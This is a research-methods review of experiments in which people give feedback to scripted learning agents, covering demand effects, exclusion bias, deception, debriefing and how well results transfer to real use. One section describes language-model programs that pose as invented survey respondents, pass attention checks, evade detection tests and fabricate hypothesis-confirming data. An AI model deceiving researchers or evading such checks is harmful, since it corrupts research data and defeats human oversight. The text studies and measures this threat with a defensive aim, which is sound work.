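The lowest value combines the hints that would shrink the difference most, and the highest combines those that would increase it most.

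In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues tested how hints about the researchers' expectations affected responses on eleven common tasks. The weak hint said that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. The strong hint said "You will do us a favor" if you do more, or less, than you normally would. On average, responses to the "more" and "less" versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations with the weak hint and 0.6 with the strong one.

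Suppose that on a feedback slider from −50 to 50, like the one used with the virtual dogs, people give the same step an average of 10 points after a bad history and −11 after a good one, with a standard deviation of 22. If the slider is as sensitive as the average task, weak hints would move responses about 3 points apart, and strong hints would move them about 13 points apart.

| | After a bad history | After a good history | Difference |
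|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 10 | −11 | 21 |
| Weak hints | 8.5 to 11.5 | −12.5 to −9.5 | 18 to 24 |
| Strong hints | 3.5 to 16.5 | −17.5 to −4.5 | 8 to 34 |

Even the strong hints leave a positive difference, so pressure to please the researchers could not explain all of it. But sensitivity to hints varies by task. At the highest sensitivity that de Quidt and colleagues found, 1.06 standard deviations, strong hints would give a range of about −2 to 44 points, which includes no difference. With 15 to 20 people per group, sampling error would add about 15 points of uncertainty either way.

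One of the method's two assumptions is that people tend to do what the hint asks. To test this, de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task without a hint and then again with a strong one. About 65 percent moved in the requested direction, 30 percent didn't change their answer and 5 percent moved the other way. Testing the same people twice gave results close to those from separate groups, so a researcher studying feedback could easily add this test by repeating a few of the agent's moves at the end of a session.

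The other assumption, which researchers can't test directly, is that the hints are stronger than any cues already in the experiment. This is more doubtful when participants are used to being deceived, because they may not believe the hints. Their answers would then barely change, and the narrow range would be falsely reassuring. De Quidt and colleagues avoided lying by saying only what they expected from people who saw those particular instructions, which was true for both hints.

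In their experiments, weak hints moved ultimatum game responders, who were among the most sensitive participants, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Telling responders that they were training an AI had a larger effect, about 0.4 to 0.7, so a vague sense of what the researchers wanted probably doesn't explain all of it. Pressure as strong as an open request might explain it. The comparison is rough because Treiman and colleagues averaged many choices per person, which can make an effect look larger in standard deviations.

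### Small effects online

Online participants who know a study's hypothesis often don't act on it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. They told randomly chosen participants the purpose of the experiment, and also offered some of them money for responding as the researchers expected. The information had no detectable effect on the results. The payments sometimes had an effect, but not on average.

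Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. Their 2,254 participants updated their beliefs about the hypothesis when told it, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed their behavior, judgments or attitudes.

Inattention could explain part of these results, since people can't act on a hint they haven't read. In a sample chosen to represent the US population, de Quidt and colleagues found that attentive participants responded more to hints. About 65 percent of that sample failed an attention check. Careful participants, whom researchers usually want, may therefore respond to hints more than the averages suggest.

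The effect of cues about the hypothesis also varies widely between studies. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies and finds that telling people what to expect shifts responses toward the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the predicted range for a new effect runs from −0.46 to 0.89, and the negative values fit Orne's observation that people sometimes respond against the hypothesis. Cues could therefore create a false result in one study and hide a real one in another.

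The problem could be worse in robot experiments than in online surveys. Mummolo and Peterson note that people in laboratories pick up cues mainly from the researchers they meet, and that an automated survey removes this contact. In a robot study, an experimenter may be standing beside a machine they built, and participants may be reluctant to criticize it. Online survey participants also usually see only one version of the material, while someone training a robot sees a long series of successes and failures and has more chances to notice a pattern.

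Orne showed how much a setting can matter by having people sit alone for four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room. One group signed a release form and had a red "panic button". The other group had no button and was told that they were controls. Neither group was deprived of anything, but they differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures used in sensory deprivation research. Six of the differences were significant at the 10 percent level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

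But a laboratory doesn't always make people compliant. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong pressure in opposite directions to laboratory participants and two online groups. The pressure did not eliminate or reverse any of the four classic results they tested. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review such evidence and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. The decisions in these studies were mostly about money, though, and participants lose no money by moving a slider labelled "good robot". In one of the earlier online tasks, which was to press keys for ten minutes, unpaid participants responded about 3.5 times as much to strong hints as paid participants did.

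### Asking people what they believed

A belief check can show whether participants saw through the script, but those who did have a reason to hide it. Most know that they aren't supposed to understand too much, and that admitting they do may invalidate their data. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called the result a "pact of ignorance" and gave an example of a question that encourages it: "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?"

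He recommended starting with an open question, such as "What do you think that the experiment is about?", and encouraging people who don't know to guess. Specific questions come much later. For a scripted agent, the order could be:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. How did the agent decide what to do?
3. Did anything about the agent seem odd?
4. Did your feedback change what it did? If so, when did you notice?

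These questions are less leading than the responsiveness rating that Ho and colleagues used. The interviewer should also not know how the participant behaved.

The best time for these questions is after the last piece of feedback and before the researchers explain the study. Asking earlier could create the suspicion that the questions are meant to measure. But people asked late may work out the hypothesis only then, by looking back at their own behavior. To avoid this, Orne described the whole procedure to a separate group who never took part and asked them what it was for. If this group can predict the results from the instructions alone, participants might have done so too, though this doesn't prove that they did.

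A check of what participants believed also needs a comparison group. In *Evaluating Social Engineering Risks in AI-based Interaction using Biometrics* (2026), 27.3 percent of participants thought they had been dealing with a person when their counterpart was a language model. People can be equally wrong about whether an agent is learning. Suppose 30 percent of those who train a scripted dog say it wasn't learning. If 25 percent say the same about a dog that really was learning, few of the 30 percent had detected the script.

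### Leaving out the doubters

Researchers often exclude participants who saw through the deception. Doing so can create false differences between conditions, because the agent's behavior affects who becomes suspicious.

For example, suppose 60 of every 100 trainers are generous and average 20 points on the slider, while the other 40 are strict and average −20. One group sees a dog that improves and another sees a dog that keeps making mistakes. Neither script changes anyone's feedback, so both groups average 4 points. With the improving dog, 10 percent of both kinds of trainer become suspicious. With the dog that keeps making mistakes, half of the strict trainers become suspicious because they have been scolding it without effect.

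| | Improving dog | Dog that keeps failing |
|---|---|---|
| Generous trainers left | 54 | 54 |
| Strict trainers left | 36 | 20 |
| Average feedback before exclusion | 4 | 4 |
| Average feedback after exclusion | 4 | 9.2 |

After suspicious participants are excluded, people seem to be kinder to the dog that keeps failing. But if the scripts produce different rates of suspicion, the exclusions make the comparison unfair. Researchers can avoid this error by analyzing everyone they assigned to a group, then reporting separately how the results change without the suspicious participants. They should also decide what counts as suspicion before seeing the data. A check for general distrust of researchers, given before the agent appears, would be a safer basis for exclusion because the script can't affect it.

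### Deception and debriefing

Scripted agents often require some deception, and researchers may add more to make it convincing. In *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, participants responded to 100 computer-generated offers that they believed came from earlier participants. To support this story, the researchers had them record 20 offers of their own, supposedly for future participants.

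*Altered neural responses to social fairness in bipolar disorder* used a similar story, and justified it as a way to give everyone the same task while keeping it realistic. It also told participants that their pay would depend on their earnings in the game, but gave everyone €5. This is harder to defend, because participants made choices believing that their pay depended on them. Paying everyone the maximum, as Ho and colleagues did, at least leaves nobody worse off.

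Deception also harms other researchers' work, because people who expect lies are more likely to look for a script. One of Orne's participants remarked that "Psychologists always lie!" Mummolo and Peterson argue that hiding a study's purpose may often be unnecessary, since knowing it changed so little in their experiments. But telling people that the agent can't learn, unlike telling them the hypothesis, removes their reason to teach it.

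Researchers can make some cover stories true. If they record people's feedback on a scripted agent and later use it to train a real one, they can honestly tell participants that their feedback will train an agent, as long as they don't claim that the agent on the screen is already learning. They can also show a recording of a real learner and say that it is a recording. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) describes a study that used partial deception. The researchers labeled some players as AI although no AI took part, but they told the truth about the payment rule and the consequences of people's choices, and explained the labels at the end.

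This explanation, called debriefing, should cover what the agent really did, why the researchers concealed it and what will happen to the data. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. It also helps to tell them that the script, not their teaching, caused the agent's failures, since some may have blamed themselves. Researchers may need to ask people not to discuss the script until the study is over, because rumors are among the cues Orne listed. Debriefing may not undo a habit like the one Treiman and colleagues reported.

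## Artificial tasks and what carries over to real use

A feedback model is useful only if it holds outside the experiment that measured it, a property called external validity. Fitting f = F(a, h, g, b) + e to people's judgments of a virtual dog gives numbers such as how many slider points people deduct for a wasted step. Those numbers come from one group of people, at one rate of pay, using one screen, in sessions of one length. The direction of an effect may carry over to other settings even if its size doesn't. Knowing the direction is enough for a designer who only needs to know whether an action was better than usual, but not for one who has to weigh praise against a penalty for using too much power.

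### Stakes and attention

Participants usually face no consequences for careless feedback. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that people who answer political or product surveys may see their opinions change something, while participants in scientific surveys get only their pay. Similarly, participants who train a scripted dog get paid and leave, whereas someone who carelessly praises a household robot has to live with the result. Treiman and colleagues' participants did change their behavior to train an AI that only strangers would meet, but this cost them just a few cents. An experimenter could vary the stakes by paying some participants according to how well an agent performs after learning from their feedback, while keeping the script the same for everyone.

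Participants also tend to know more than users at home, who aren't shown the right answer before they judge a robot. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a scripted robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game in which the player looks for three matching cards among twelve. Before each of the robot's turns, participants tried to solve the same board and were then shown the correct cards on their screens. The time they took was unrelated to the scores they gave the robot (r = 0.03), probably because everyone knew the answer by then.

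Small changes in wording can affect how often people give feedback. In their first Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told trainers to press a key "if it has made a good/bad move". In the second, they told trainers to press it if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent, and people gave feedback less often to an agent with the same learning algorithm. These were separate experiments, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But a designer who worked out what silence means under the first instruction could easily misread it under the second.

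### When the agent ignores its trainer

It hardly matters that a scripted agent ignores feedback for a few steps, but in a long session the trainer may scold the same mistake ten times and see no change. Some people will scold harder out of frustration, and others will give up. A live learner might have corrected the mistake after the second scolding, before its trainer reached that point. A model fitted to the whole scripted session would include these reactions to being ignored, and could treat giving up as approval.

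Knox and colleagues' second Tetris experiment provides some evidence on how much responsiveness matters. Thirty people trained agents that played worse when neglected, 30 trained agents whose bad moves followed another trainer's record, and 19 trained agents that always chose the move they predicted would please the trainer most. Among the trainers analyzed, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, but the third group's agents learned to play better than those in the other two groups.

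The researchers then looked only at the 36 people who had trained their agents reasonably well, because a deliberately bad move is hard to notice when the agent plays badly anyway. Among them, people whose agents reacted to neglect gave more feedback than those whose agents always played their best (p < 0.1). They also gave more than people whose agents followed another trainer's record, but the paper reports no significance test for that comparison, which is the one that isolates responsiveness. The researchers also selected these 36 people by how well their agents had learned, which depends partly on the feedback itself. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people may respond to an agent that reacts to them.

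More feedback did not produce better agents. Knox and colleagues suggest that the trainers' frustration may have made their feedback worse, or that the bad moves led to positions from which the agent learned little. To distinguish these explanations, they propose keeping the moves each agent experienced but replacing the trainers' feedback with feedback from a fixed formula. If the agents still learned badly, the positions would be the cause.

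### A bar that falls with every press

The trainer's on-screen display matters too. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people train a live Tetris learner over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days (*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*). Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar graph of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 also saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

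The researchers measured uncertainty by how much the current position differed from positions that had already received feedback. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to the three most similar ones, then

uncertainty = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃.

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, uncertainty is 3.2. When the trainer gives feedback, the current position joins the list at a distance of zero. The three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and uncertainty drops to 1.2. The drop is the same whether the trainer praised or scolded the move, and whether or not the trainer was right.

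| Compared with people who saw only the game | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Moves trained | 6.7 times as many | 3.7 times as many |
| Feedback given | 2.7 times as much | 4.9 times as much |
| Feedback per move (estimated from the averages) | 0.4 times as much | 1.3 times as much |
| Lines the final agent cleared per game (927 with no graph) | 1,242 | 645 |

Both graphs increased the total amount of feedback significantly. But people who saw the performance graph mostly trained for longer and seem to have given less feedback per move than the control group. A model of feedback frequency fitted to data from one display would therefore be wrong for the other, even though the learning algorithm was the same.

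Li and colleagues conclude that people improve whatever number they see, so showing performance raises performance and showing uncertainty lowers uncertainty. The evidence is better for the claim about uncertainty. The differences in the agents' final scores were not significant (p = 0.27 and 0.24), although the abstract presents the performance graph as an improvement. In a longer version of the paper, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues simulated a trainer who gives poor feedback just to lower the displayed uncertainty. The simulation shows that such a distraction could explain the worse scores, but does not show that this happened.

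The experiment also shows how long people train an agent when they are free to stop. Everyone in the control group had stopped by about 2,800 moves, while some people who saw a graph carried on. A scripted session has a fixed length, so it includes feedback from people who would already have left. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023) followed people for longer, covering 40 people and 200 sessions, an average of five each, with a robot that did learn. A script would be hard to sustain for that long, because someone who comes back for a fifth session expects the robot to have learned from the first four.

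### Crowd workers, annotators and users

The people who supply the feedback may also differ from the people who will use the system. Crowd workers are paid by the task and usually see an agent once. Trained annotators follow written guidelines, so a model fitted to their ratings partly reflects the guidelines. Ordinary users have their own goals and can stop whenever they like. In earlier experiments, dog trainers used silence to mean disapproval more than Mechanical Turk workers did, and educated raters penalized major factual errors more than crowd workers did.

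Even people from similar backgrounds can judge by different rules. Georgiou and colleagues fitted each participant's scores with

score = β₀ + β_c c + β_f f,

where c is how many of the robot's three cards belonged to the solution and f is how many of the four features (number, shape, color and fill) satisfied the rules. For nine participants only c had a significant effect, for seven only f did, and for 20 both did. Suppose the robot picks two correct cards that satisfy none of the rules with the third, then picks no correct cards but satisfies three rules. The first nine people would call this a step backward and the other seven would call it progress. An average over everyone could show no change at all, which would be wrong for all 16 of them. If users included more people of one type, the average would change although no individual judged any differently.

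Participants' familiarity with machine learning showed no clear relation to the rule they used. This is mildly encouraging for studies that recruit students, but 27 of the 36 participants were students, so there were only nine others to compare them with.

Trainers also differ in how well they teach. In Knox and colleagues' second experiment, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game late in training and 47 cleared more than 100, so a model of the average trainer would describe very few of the people who trained them.

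### Answers written by AI

Some online participants may have a program answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys using a language model. It gives the model an invented person's age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of earlier answers, and types with plausible pauses and mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless respondents. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it. Orne worried about participants doing this to be helpful, and a program could do it thousands of times.

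Westwood showed that such a program can work, not how many are in use. Later estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Lowest estimate | Mechanical Turk | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, data from mid-2025 | under 10% (Prolific) | over 80% | People with at least one open answer apparently written with AI help |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 6% (Prolific) | 41% | Respondents who failed any of five tests for AI agents |
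| Prolific-funded study | under 1% (12 companies together) | 16% | Responses flagged by Prolific's own detector |

The second row comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed, so the 6 percent who failed on Prolific may include few or no AI agents. The tests caught every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, always evaded them, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and would have earned $1.

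Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study in the last row. The study's lead author, a Prolific employee, thinks the flagged responses came from older, cruder bots because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers check its detector.

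Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this debate conflates people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey alone, and agents that could maintain a false identity on a platform for months. Two of these researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is useful and could explain much of the gap between the first two rows. It also affects how researchers interpret indirect signs of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy text for other reasons.

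The effect of AI respondents on a feedback model depends on how they answer. Suppose people give a dog's step 21 more slider points after a bad history than after a good one, and 40 percent of the respondents are AI agents. If the agents ignore the history, the measured difference falls to about 13 points. If they guess the hypothesis and give a difference of 50, it rises to about 33. The virtual-dog experiments predate chatbots that could do this, but anyone who repeats them online now has to consider it. Written explanations are also at risk, since a participant in Wu's choice-blindness study who pasted the page into a chatbot could have received a fluent defense of whichever answer the page marked as chosen.

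Zhang and colleagues' most effective test was based on typing, which most feedback experiments don't require. A test based on slider movements was not among the five that worked. Experimenters could therefore add a typed question, such as why the participant gave the last score, and record the keystrokes. Asking people not to use AI may also help. Xu and Malkin found no AI-written answers among 50 Prolific participants who had received this request. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered data quality.

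### From twenty seconds to a day's work

Most agents in these experiments moved around small grids or appeared in short clips, so a viewer could see everything they did. An AI agent that writes software or searches for information may take hundreds of steps, and its user may see only the result and a summary. The user's feedback then depends on what they saw, which can differ greatly from what the agent did.

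Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and makes one serious mistake that doesn't show in the result. A rater who checks 25 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of seeing it. If the rater compares this run with an equally good-looking one without the mistake, rejects the first run if they saw the mistake, and otherwise guesses, they will prefer the run without the mistake 52.5 percent of the time. A feedback model fitted to clips in which raters saw every step would predict nearly 100 percent.

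People may also want to give a different kind of feedback on a long task. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) showed people six clips of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. In two clips it added the right ingredient. In the others it spilled onions, missed a cup, poured from an empty one or added dishwasher pods. Participants marked the part of the clip their feedback was about. They tended to mark shorter parts and take longer when the robot had made an error. When they could choose between rating the robot and telling it what to do, they chose ratings more often after successes and instructions more often after errors.

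A system that accepts only ratings would therefore miss what people most want to say when something goes wrong. This probably matters more in a long task, where one bad rating could refer to any of hundreds of steps. But the salad study does not show that people can find the right part of a much longer record. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) expect people to spend more time supervising robots and correcting their mistakes than teaching them directly. Most scripted experiments have not studied this kind of supervision and correction.

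Scripts can still help here. An experimenter could record a long run by a real AI agent, plant one bad step, and show all participants the same result. Some would get the full record, some a summary that mentions the step, and some a summary that leaves it out. Comparing their ratings would show how much of the feedback depends on what the agent did and how much on how it was reported. Varying the length of the record would show when people stop reading.

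### A worked transfer test

The most direct test of whether a feedback model carries over is to fit it to people's feedback on scripted behavior and then use it to predict their feedback to a live learner. A few results already suggest some carryover. Cui and colleagues' face-reading network carried over from a taxi game to a robot arm, and people kept praising each correct step when Ho and colleagues replaced scripted dogs with live learners. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* notes that most studies of reactions to robot errors analyze the reactions only afterward. In its live test with 28 people, a system that used their reactions detected errors faster than one that waited for users to report them.

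Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to participants' scores, and it explained an average of 84 percent of the variation in each participant's scores. A full transfer test would also try the formula on new behavior. The robot ended every board by finding the answer, which nearly always earned a 10. Based on the published averages, a simpler model that uses only whether the robot had succeeded explains about 57 percent of the variation across all participants. The test should therefore measure how much the formula adds to that simpler model, and whether it still does so with new behavior.

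For a full test, suppose an experimenter scores each action's quality q from 0 to 10, and m is the average quality of the agent's last five actions. Fitting two models to scripted sessions gives these made-up results, in slider points:

- action only: feedback = −20 + 5q,
- action and history: feedback = −10 + 3q + 4(q − m).

The experimenter fixes these numbers, then has new people train a live learner. The table shows four moments from such a session.

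| Moment | q | m | Actual feedback | Action only | Action and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early improvement | 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Steady progress | 6 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Skilled routine | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 17 |
| Late slip | 5 | 9 | −4 | 5 | −11 |

The mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual feedback, is 66 for the action-only model and 18 for the model with history, a 72 percent reduction. Always predicting 5 points would give an error of 94. The history model's predictions are about 4 points too low on average. If this is only because people are a little kinder to a live learner, it doesn't matter for an algorithm like COACH, because adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a situation doesn't affect what it learns.

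A real test needs many people, and the experimenter should compare the models' errors for each person. Some error is unavoidable. If a person's feedback to two identical moves has a mean squared difference of 20, no model can be expected to achieve a mean squared error below about 10. The experimenter should also plot the errors over time, since frustration with the script would make predictions of later feedback less accurate.

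If the model fails, a third group could help explain why. These people would watch a replay of someone else's live learner and give it feedback, believing that it was learning from them. They would see the same moves as the original trainer, but their feedback would change nothing. If the model predicted their feedback well but the original trainers' badly, the likely cause would be the live learner's responsiveness to feedback. If it predicted both badly, the learner probably did things that the script never covered.

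The last step is to train agents with each model, because a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better agent. When Georgiou and colleagues used each participant's formula to train a simulated learner, it learned the game significantly better from some sensible scoring rules than from others. A model could predict most feedback accurately and still mispredict it for the few actions the agent has to choose between.
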